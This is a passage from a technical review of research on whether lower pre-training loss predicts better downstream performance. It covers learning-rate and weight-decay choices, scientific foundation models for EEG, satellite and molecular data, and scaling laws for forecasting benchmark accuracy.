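|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.062 higher | 0.1 lower | 0.8 higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.102 higher | 2.1 lower | 2.5 higher |
| 1 billion parameters, 2.5 trillion tokens | 0.055 higher | 1.3 higher | 1.9 higher |

In each row, the two versions trained on the same amount of data and differ only in the learning rate during mid-training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, lowering the rate improved the loss and the scores before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning that version was clearly worse than the other. These comparisons test learning-rate decay better than the published checkpoints do, though each seems to use one pre-training run per schedule.

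Their results without mid-training show where some of the gain comes from. The table compares two 8-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning:

| Test | Constant rate | Constant, then lowered to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 42.5 | 39.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 42.7 | 43.7 |

The constant-rate model was better at following instructions and avoiding misconceptions but slightly worse on exam questions. The 1-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Lowering the rate may therefore still make sense for a developer who mainly wants factual knowledge.

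The best fine-tuning learning rates also fit the account by Rofin and colleagues. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the constant-rate version did best at $3\times10^{-4}$ and the other six did best at $1\times10^{-4}$, as one would expect if flatter models tolerate larger steps.

Developers may not have to drop learning rate decay entirely. Watts and colleagues found that in models with 60 million parameters, a shorter decay phase gave a better balance between learning new code and forgetting old text. Higher peak learning rates also improved this balance. The largest models in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the effect remains untested at the sizes where pre-training is most expensive.

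### Weight decay during pre-training

The choice of weight decay, like the choice of learning-rate schedule, can improve the pre-training loss at the expense of fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studies weight decay and defines plasticity as how well a pre-trained model learns a new task during fine-tuning.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so only weights that keep helping the model predict text can stay large. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a typical weight decay of 0.1, the fraction is 0.004%, which would shrink a weight by about a third over 10,000 steps if nothing offset the decay. With a weight decay of 1.0, the weight would shrink by 98%.

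The clearest reversal came from a version of OLMo-2-1B trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter:

| Weight decay | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Third |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | First |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Second |

The ranks are based on an average over six datasets of worked solutions, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. A developer choosing by pre-training loss, or by benchmark scores before fine-tuning, would have picked the worst of the three. The five-point drop at a weight decay of 1.0 contradicts Han and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay doesn't seem to affect performance before fine-tuning.

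One weakness of this comparison is that the model with a weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, while Han and colleagues trained the other two themselves. Some other difference between the projects could have contributed. The overall pattern doesn't depend on it, however, because four other groups of models gave similar results:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best after fine-tuning |
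|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning was one step higher than the one that gave the lowest loss. In the fifth group, they were the same. This comparison covers only the weight decay values for which the researchers fine-tuned models. The disagreement is consistent but small, and very strong weight decay, such as 10, could badly damage pre-training.

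The advantage of stronger weight decay also held when the researchers changed the pre-training learning rate. In a further test with 216 fine-tuned models, it held across different fine-tuning learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays, so one poorly chosen fine-tuning setting is unlikely to have caused the result.

Han and colleagues proposed three possible reasons for the benefit. First, linear probes for a text's sentiment or topic were generally more accurate at every layer of models with stronger weight decay, so fine-tuning may only need to adjust useful features instead of learning them. Second, strong weight decay simplified the attention layers. At a weight decay of 1.0, the matrices that determine which words a model compares needed only about half as many independent directions as usual, which might keep them from fitting accidental details of the pre-training text. Third, the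 gap between loss on training text and loss on new text was smaller, a sign of less overfitting.

All three changed along with weight decay, so the experiments can't show which of them, if any, improved fine-tuning. The researchers described these explanations as correlational. The probe result is the most useful in practice, because probe accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning and takes little compute to measure.

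Stronger weight decay seems to help a model learn new material, and less forgetting is probably not the main reason for its benefit. Some models that learned the new tasks better also lost more of their earlier benchmark performance during fine-tuning. The experiments with noise and learning rates, by contrast, mostly concern how much a model retains from pre-training.

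## Models pre-trained on scientific and sensor data

Labelling data is expensive in many sciences because a neurologist has to read each brain recording, for example, or a laboratory has to test each molecule. Researchers have therefore pre-trained models on plentiful unlabelled data, as is done with language models. Three studies examined whether lower pre-training loss also improves downstream results in these fields. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) studied electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied satellite measurements, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) studied molecules.

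| | EEG | Satellite | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training set | 79,910 hours | 3.2 billion pixels, one year each | 42.4 billion tokens |
| Encoder parameters | 5.8 million to 2.0 billion | 7 to 278 million | 0.06 to 204 million |
| Downstream tasks | 23 | 15 | 36 |

### What the models learn to predict

Pre-training the EEG encoders starts with a separate network, the tokenizer, which assigns a code to each one-second stretch of each electrode's signal. The encoder then gets a recording with half of these stretches hidden and predicts their codes. The downstream tasks include recognizing sleep stages, emotions, imagined movements and signs of disease.

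The chemical models are pre-trained to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as text. The text uses a standard notation called SMILES, in which acetic acid is CC(=O)O, and a random 15% of the symbols are hidden. Predicting some symbols, such as the equals sign for a double bond, requires knowledge of chemistry, while predicting others, such as a closing bracket, mostly requires knowledge of the notation. Downstream, the models predict properties such as toxicity, solubility and energy.

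The satellite encoders don't fill in anything. Each training example is a year of radar and optical measurements of one 10-metre square of land. The encoder processes two random selections of 8 or 16 dates from that year and learns to produce similar features for both. During pre-training, an extra network called a projector turns these features into $P$ outputs, and the loss, known as Barlow Twins, is

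$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of examples, between output $i$ for one selection and output $j$ for the other, and $\lambda$ is 0.005. The first sum is small when each output agrees across the two selections. The second sum is small when different outputs carry different information, which prevents the network from repeating one useful output. The downstream tasks include identifying crops and detecting changes in land use.

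### Longer training on brain recordings

The EEG study's main example of a reversal is Atom-L, an encoder with 46 million parameters. Between 30 and 50 passes through its training data, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average score after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Molecule-B, which has 5.8 million parameters, shows a reversal with frozen features. Its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 between 10 and 50 passes, and its linear-probe score fell from 52.98% to 51.71%. (Atom and Molecule are names of EEG collections. Each has its own tokenizer and therefore its own codes to predict, so losses are comparable only within a collection.)

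The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class so that common classes don't dominate:

| Passes through the data | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-L, fine-tuned | 57.98 | 57.86 | 59.05 | 56.79 | 57.07 |
| Atom-L, linear probe | 53.98 | 53.67 | 54.09 | 53.64 | 53.53 |
| Molecule-B, fine-tuned | 55.50 | 55.77 | 56.46 | 56.73 | 55.34 |
| Molecule-B, linear probe | 52.98 | 52.29 | 52.10 | 51.69 | 51.71 |

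Atom-L's two-point drop is measured from the best of five checkpoints, so selection explains part of it. The drop from the first checkpoint in the table is 0.9 points. One dataset, on neurodegenerative disease, accounts for 40% of the two-point drop. Atom-L's score on this two-class task fell from 55% to 37%, where guessing gives 50%. The dataset covers 31 people, so each test set has only about three. On the six tasks with data from more than 150 people or nights, Atom-L's average score rose by 0.7 points between 30 and 50 passes.

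A larger Molecule encoder, Molecule-L, provides better evidence of a reversal after fine-tuning. Its score fell from 58.73% to 56.70% over the last 10 of its 30 passes, and it declined on 16 of the 23 tasks.

The linear-probe result for Molecule-B is the most convincing of these. Its linear-probe scores fell on 18 tasks and rose on four, and the largest rise was on a dataset with about 16 test examples. Yet its fine-tuned score improved until 40 passes. The encoder apparently became a better starting point for fine-tuning while its features became less useful to a linear classifier.

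These declines are small compared with the total benefit of pre-training. An encoder of Molecule-B's size that started from random weights scored only 44.70% after fine-tuning.

There are at least two possible causes besides a poor match between objective and tasks. The learning rate fell throughout pre-training, and Rofin and colleagues linked this kind of decay to more fragile language models. The losses also seem to have been measured on the training recordings, which the encoders processed up to 50 times, so some of the improvement could be memorization.

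### Longer training on molecules

The chemical study avoids both problems. Sagawa and Kojima kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and measured the loss on molecules held out from training. They followed a model with 4.87 million parameters through four passes over the data. While the loss kept falling, fine-tuned performance levelled off early and linear-probe performance tended to get worse. Downstream performance peaked before the end of the first pass, so repeated training on the same molecules can't explain why it stopped improving.

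Sagawa and Kojima also varied model size and the amount of data separately. For each of the 36 tasks, they calculated the rank correlation between pre-training loss and downstream error. A positive value means that lower loss went with better performance. Their table gives these counts:

| What varied | Models or checkpoints | Positive after fine-tuning | Positive with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
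| Model size | 7 | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Amount of data | 5 | 27 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Training time | 17 | 10 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

(The paper's text gives 26 negative correlations for linear probes over training time, but according to its table that is the number for fine-tuning.)

The last row looks worse than it is because a rank correlation ignores the size of a change. A score that levels off early and then drops slightly at each checkpoint gets a strongly negative value. The 36 tasks also overlap. Four are closely related energies of the same molecules, and all four have a correlation of −0.47 after fine-tuning. Still, a developer choosing a checkpoint by loss would have taken the last one and gained little or nothing from most of the training.

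### Larger models as a counterexample

The first row of the table clearly fits the usual assumption that better upstream performance leads to better downstream performance. Larger chemical models had lower loss and, after fine-tuning, tended to do better on every task. Some gains were large even among the bigger models. For example, increasing model size from 26 to 204 million parameters nearly halved the error in predicting a molecule's free energy, from 0.554 to 0.297.

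However, the largest model is more than 3,000 times the size of the smallest, which has a single layer and does badly at almost everything. Over such a wide range, a correlation can be positive even if the relationship reverses among the largest models. On all six tasks that involve excitation energies (the energy needed to move a molecule into a higher electronic state), error was lowest at 2.3 or 4.9 million parameters and then rose slightly. In one of these tasks, it fell from 0.0357 to 0.0291 over the first four sizes, then rose to 0.0302 for the largest model.

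In the EEG study, too, larger encoders did better after fine-tuning. Increasing the encoder from 5.8 million to 369 million parameters raised the average score by 1.6 to 2.7 points in each of the three collections. Linear-probe scores rose less consistently.

Lower loss itself was therefore probably not the reason larger chemical models did better. If it were, lowering the loss by training longer should have helped too. Abnar and colleagues found that larger image models and longer training moved performance along the same curve, but with chemical models they clearly didn't. Liu and colleagues found that larger language models had better features even at equal loss, and something similar may be true of chemical models. Loss would then predict performance across model sizes only because both improve with size.

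### The loss scale of 395 satellite models

In the satellite study, loss predicted downstream performance poorly even when model size varied. Ball and colleagues trained 395 models with different encoder sizes, projector sizes and amounts of data, and combined each model's results on 15 tasks into one score. The correlation between loss and this score was −0.18, and the rank correlation was −0.16. Both are negative, as expected if lower loss means a higher score, but a correlation of −0.18 means that loss explains only about 3% of the variance in the score.

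A wider projector has more terms in its loss, so the raw losses weren't comparable. The researchers measured every loss on held-out data and divided it by $P+\lambda P(P-1)$, where $P$ is the number of projector outputs. This put all 395 runs on one numerical scale, but equal values don't necessarily mean the same thing.

Suppose a network fails completely to match the two selections of dates and all the correlations are zero. The raw loss is then $P$, and the adjusted loss is

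$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(P-1)}$$

This is 0.167 with 1,000 outputs but only 0.020 with 10,000, so the same failure would look more than eight times worse with the narrower projector. The sweep mixed four projector widths, which may partly explain why the overall correlation is weak. Calculating the correlation separately for each width would be a fairer test.

The researchers also divided the runs into nine groups by training compute and, in each group, compared the model with the lowest loss to the one with the highest score. Their scores differed by 0.049 on average. Since the best scores rose by 0.089 for every tenfold increase in compute, closing that gap would take about $10^{0.049/0.089}\approx 3.6$ times as much compute. Ball and colleagues give a range of two to five times. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the highest-scoring model was selected using the same score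 as the comparison, so part of its lead may be luck.

Choosing encoders by score or by loss also led to different sizes. With ten times the compute, the encoder with the best score was about 2.3 times larger, while the one with the best loss was hardly any larger. Later results supported choosing by score. Ball and colleagues trained encoders with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, all far larger than any in the sweep, and the score rose with size from 0.572 to 0.608. An earlier version of the model, described in *TESSERA* (2025), had also improved with size and compute on a crop-classification task in Austria. Pre-training on satellite data produces useful features, but its loss is a poor way to choose between models.

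### Curvature and gradient similarity

Using checkpoints from their four-pass training run, Sagawa and Kojima tested two possible replacements for the loss. One was the trace of the Hessian, the measure of flatness that Liu and colleagues had linked to better transfer. Like the loss, it fell almost steadily during pre-training, while downstream performance levelled off or fluctuated. Its correlation with fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive across tasks. It also has only one value per checkpoint, so it can't identify different best checkpoints for different tasks.

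The other was the principal gradient-based measurement (PGM) distance, which compares the update that pre-training would make to the weights with the update that the downstream task would make. If $g_{\text{pre}}$ and $g_{\text{task}}$ are the two average gradients, the distance is

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{task}}-g_{\text{pre}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{pre}}\rVert}$$

A small distance should mean that both tasks move the weights in similar directions. In practice, the distance correlated only weakly with linear-probe performance, did not reliably predict fine-tuned performance, and changed in a similar way for every task.

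The formula may be part of the problem. If both gradients keep their directions but shrink to half their length, the distance doubles. If the downstream gradient is much larger than the pre-training gradient, the distance is close to $1/\lVert g_{\text{pre}}\rVert$, which doesn't depend on the task. The paper offers a different explanation. In a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's weights, the fine-tuned models stayed close to their starting checkpoints, and their final positions varied with the checkpoint and the task. The direction of pre-training may therefore be a poor guide to where a good solution lies.

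Sagawa and Kojima suggest testing checkpoints now and then on a small validation set from the intended task. That requires some labelled data in advance, but it is the only method in their study that would have detected the decline.

### Whether the objective rewards unneeded detail

A common explanation for these results is that predicting hidden parts of a signal trains a model to learn details that the downstream tasks don't need. An EEG encoder might lower its loss by learning how a loose electrode behaves, which doesn't help it recognize sleep stages. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly. A direct test would pre-train the same encoder on the same data with different objectives and compare how downstream performance changes as training continues.

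In the chemical study, the model's loss on the downstream molecules fell along with its loss on the pre-training molecules, even though it had not been trained on the downstream ones. The model got better at filling in the downstream molecules' strings but no better at predicting their properties, so unfamiliar molecules are an unlikely cause of the lack of improvement.

Results also differed between properties of the same molecules. As pre-training continued, lower loss was associated with better fine-tuned predictions of heat capacity (a correlation of 0.87) but worse predictions of free energy (−0.47). The molecules, the number of examples and the pre-trained weights were the same for both, so the difference must have something to do with the properties. This supports some kind of task mismatch. But the unneeded-detail explanation gives no way to tell in advance which properties will be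 predicted less well, and Sagawa and Kojima found no clear pattern when they compared the correlations with dataset size, string length and other simple statistics.

Some evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. The law that the researchers fitted to their losses implies that the model with 4.87 million parameters ended with a loss of about 0.07, or a typical probability of 93% for the correct symbol. Since the model had so little left to learn from most hidden symbols, later improvements could easily concern rare details of notation. They could also concern difficult chemistry, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

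The differences between frozen and fine-tuned models are evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which the model discards useful information to make room for detail. For zero-point vibrational energy, another property of the same molecules, lower loss was associated with better predictions after fine-tuning (0.77) but worse predictions with a linear probe (−0.67). If the model had lost the relevant information, predictions after fine-tuning should have worsened too. More likely, the information became harder for a linear probe to use, as in the last layers of some image networks. The choice of probe also matters for EEG. Averaging the features over time and electrodes gave a mean score of 44.7% across 26 encoders, while keeping them separate gave 49.6%.

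The satellite models can't support the explanation, because their objective doesn't involve predicting hidden signal. It could have the opposite fault. Training the encoder to produce the same features from different dates could lead it to ignore anything visible on only a few of them, such as a short flood, even if a downstream task depends on it. Ball and colleagues suggest that the loss mostly reflects cloud cover and the timing of satellite passes, and that the encoder may learn to match the two selections in ways unrelated to conditions on the ground, but they did not test either suggestion. Comparing losses on cloudy and clear locations would be a simple first test.

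## Predicting task accuracy at larger scale from smaller runs

Before training a large language model, developers want to predict how well it will do on particular tasks. They usually do this in two steps. First, they train a series of small models and fit a law that predicts loss from compute, or from model size and the amount of training data. Then they fit a second formula, mostly to the same models, that converts loss into task accuracy. Putting the large model's predicted loss into this formula gives its predicted accuracy.

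Researchers broadly agree that the loss is predictable, but they disagree about how loss converts to accuracy and whether to use the loss at all.

### An exponential law for average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested the method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained them on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. For models trained on the same collection, the average error over 17 tasks followed the loss $L$ on held-out C4 text:

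$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate at very high loss, and $k$ and $\gamma$ determine how quickly the error falls from there. With invented constants of $\epsilon = 0.9$, $k = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, the law gives:

| Loss | Average error | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 77.9% | |
| 3.0 | 70.1% | 7.8 |
| 2.5 | 57.2% | 12.9 |
| 2.0 | 35.9% | 21.3 |

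At lower losses, the same improvement in loss reduces the predicted error rate by more, so mistakes in the predicted loss also matter more. With these constants, a mistake of 0.05 nats shifts the predicted error rate by 1.6 points at a loss of 2.5 and by 2.7 points at a loss of 2.0.

Such a law could arise when a task requires an exact answer. Suppose the answer has five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$. It then produces the whole answer with probability $e^{-5L}$, which is 3% at a perplexity of 2, 13% at 1.5 and 62% at 1.1. Gadre and colleagues fitted all three constants to data instead of deriving them from the answer's length. Gordon and colleagues had found the same kind of exponential relation between loss and BLEU in translation.

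The main test was a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama. Using models that together took a twentieth of its compute, Gadre and colleagues predicted its average error to within 0.05% of the true value. Such a close match is partly luck, because even with 1,000 questions per task, the choice of questions alone would give the 17-task average a standard error of about 0.4 points. The method's other predictions were less close but still good. They were off by 0.14% for a model of this size trained on C4, by 2.94% for one trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

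The accuracy predictions depended heavily on one training run, of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which took almost nine tenths of the compute behind the forecast. Without it, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Predicting loss took much less compute. Without using that model, the researchers predicted the loss of both large RedPajama runs to within 0.7%, with about 1/300 of the compute of the 900-billion-token run.

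### Averages and single tasks

Predictions for individual tasks were much worse. The table gives the errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the true error rate:

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

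If a model actually gets 35% of HellaSwag's questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would put that figure at 63% or 7%, which is too inaccurate to be useful to a developer who cares about this task.

Average accuracy across many tasks can be predictable even when accuracy on the individual tasks isn't. If the predictions for 17 tasks are each off by about 5 points and the errors are unrelated, the prediction for their average is off by only about 1.2 points. Averaging also smooths out sudden changes. If ten tasks each jump from 25% to 75% accuracy at different losses, no smooth law describes any of them, but their average rises in ten steps of 5 points. Averaging doesn't help if most tasks deviate from their predictions in the same direction, for example because the large model had a poorly chosen learning rate.

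The choice of tasks also made the average easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This removed tasks that small models couldn't do, which are the hardest to forecast from small models. They reported that adding such tasks did not invalidate their results.

### Forty-six tasks sorted by the shape of their curves

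Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks and plotted each one's scores against loss. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, as the law requires. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- *Inverse*: scores got worse as the loss improved.
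- *Nonmonotonic*: scores changed direction along the way.
- *Noisy*: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- *Trendless*: scores had no clear relation to loss.
- *Breakthrough*: scores stayed low and then rose suddenly.

The 18 predictable tasks do not include all 17 that Gadre and colleagues averaged. Commonsense QA, for example, was in the average but had a nonmonotonic curve.

The researchers sorted the curves by their shape, without a numerical cut-off, so someone else might count a few more or fewer than 18. The 39% also refers to one particular formula. An S-shaped curve fits breakthrough tasks better, so they may be predictable once some of the small models have reached the steep part. Some trendless tasks were probably too hard for the models tested, the largest of which had only 6.9 billion parameters. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks are a more serious problem, because a developer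 who extends their early trend can get even the direction of change wrong.

### Changing the validation text or the test format

To compare models trained on different data, a developer has to measure their losses on the same held-out text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of this text can change which models score higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama scored higher than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4 text. When the researchers measured loss on program code instead, the C4 models scored higher at the same loss.

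None of the task scores had changed. A new validation text moves each model left or right on the plot but not up or down. RedPajama contains code and C4 consists of filtered English web pages, so measuring loss on code moves the RedPajama models towards lower loss. Three invented models show how this produces a reversal:

| Invented model | Training text | Loss on web pages | Loss on code | Task score |
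|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Web pages | 3.0 | 2.6 | 40% |
| Q | Web pages and code | 3.0 | 1.8 | 42% |
| R | Web pages and code | 3.6 | 2.6 | 30% |

P and Q have the same loss on web pages, but the model trained on the mixture scores higher. P and R have the same loss on code, but the model trained only on web pages scores higher. A developer therefore can't reuse a loss-to-accuracy curve after changing either the training text or the validation text.

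Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, a project that trained small models on many datasets. The two had ten tasks in common, and three clearly behaved differently:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA | Nonmonotonic | Clean law |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Clear trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Rising | Rising, with a different shape and amount of noise |

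BoolQ showed no trend because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. For Commonsense QA, the projects used different prompts and model designs, and Gadre and colleagues' test software offered fewer answer choices, so it is unclear from the comparison which difference mattered. The same software had wrong answer labels for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis. At least some irregular curves may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

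The researchers noted that they may have missed biases that the two projects share, and that their conclusion applies to current practice. They pointed out that training neural networks was also once unreliable and became routine as people learned how to do it.

Better tuning could be part of that progress. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper from a partly different team, Lourie and colleagues chose training settings at random. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Small models with ordinary settings can therefore have losses well above the best possible at their size, which distorts a scaling law fitted to them.

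### Probability on the wrong answers

Even with perfectly tuned models, multiple-choice accuracy would be harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to how researchers calculate accuracy. Researchers take the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write, and divide it by the total probability of the listed options. They then mark the question as right if the correct option has the largest share. The last two steps depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one.

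Take an invented question with four options. A larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that a smaller one does, but the probability of one wrong option rises even more:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Probability of each other option | 0.02 | 0.02 |
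| Loss on the correct option | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 45% | 41% |
| Chosen answer | Right | Wrong |

A larger model's loss on the correct answer can improve by 0.69 nats, which doubles that answer's probability, even as the model switches to a wrong answer. It may have learned what kind of answer the question needs, which makes every plausible option more likely, without learning which one is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options both tended to rise with compute, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

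They measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly each score correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

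A smoother score, such as the Brier score, doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share and its target, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. In the invented example, it worsens from 0.45 to 0.61 because it also depends on the shares of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that the Brier score did not restore the relationship with compute.

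They argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. If the correct option is narrowly ahead, extra probability on a wrong option can make the model's answer wrong, while less probability on it leaves the answer correct. A benchmark's total score can still be predictable, because total accuracy will change smoothly with scale if the share of questions missed this way does. The account best explains why results on single questions are erratic and why loss on the correct answer is not enough to predict accuracy. It applies only to tests with listed options, so it can't explain irregular results on tasks such as writing code.

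### Ladders of small models

Forecasts of accuracy on individual tasks can be good when they are based on loss measured on the task itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured loss on each benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, combining four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four amounts of data from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used less than 1% of the two larger models' combined compute.

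The researchers predicted task loss from model size and data with the usual formula, a constant plus two power-law terms. To convert it into accuracy, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the small models. The curve stays near chance while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near the top:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy at very high loss, $a$ is how far the curve rises above that level, $L_0$ is the loss at its midpoint, and $k$ sets its steepness. Accuracy rises as loss falls because $a$ is positive and $k$ is negative.

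| Benchmark | Relative error, 7B model | Relative error, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Commonsense QA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the top four benchmarks, the predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy for both models. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. This is impressive given that the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

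HellaSwag was among the easiest tasks to predict in the ladder study but the hardest of the four that Gadre and colleagues listed. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one study divided by accuracy and the other by error rate, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. The ladder study used a task-specific loss, an S-shaped curve and small models trained for much longer, any of which could have helped. A task's predictability evidently depends on the method as well as the task itself.

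Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. This partly tests Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, because Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss only for the benchmark as a whole. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the prediction error fell from 9.4% to 5.4% on ARC-Easy but rose from 1.3% to 18.3% on MMLU. Predictions were sometimes more accurate when they were based on the loss on general web text instead of the task's own answers. On ARC-Challenge, using the loss on C4 cut the error from 16.9% to 1.4%.

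Bhagia and colleagues suggested a way to judge in advance which forecasts to trust: checking how much a small model's task loss fluctuates over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a 0.82 correlation with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends mostly on Winogrande, which had by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without Winogrande, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33, so the check can identify a very noisy task but is a weak guide to the others.

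### A law fitted directly to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they related accuracy $Q$ to compute $C$ with two constants per benchmark:

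$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Suppose that $-\log Q$ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.30. The rescaled accuracy then goes up to its own square root each time:

| Compute | Rescaled accuracy | Actual accuracy with four options |
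|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 100 | 71% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 88% |

Accuracy rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again, so two constants are enough to describe an S-shape. The researchers fitted the law to runs with up to $6\times10^{21}$ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. These were the errors on the twelve benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Average error in points |
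|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Difficult science questions | 0.7 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday objects | 1.5 |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 1.9 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.6 |
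| HellaSwag | Continuing a text | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 |

The average error was 2.0 points. A more flexible law with more constants had a slightly larger error of 2.5 points. The simple law also fitted well for models trained on C4 instead, but only on the eight tasks where those models scored more than 10 points above chance. The models had no code or mathematics to learn from, so they stayed at chance on tasks that needed either.

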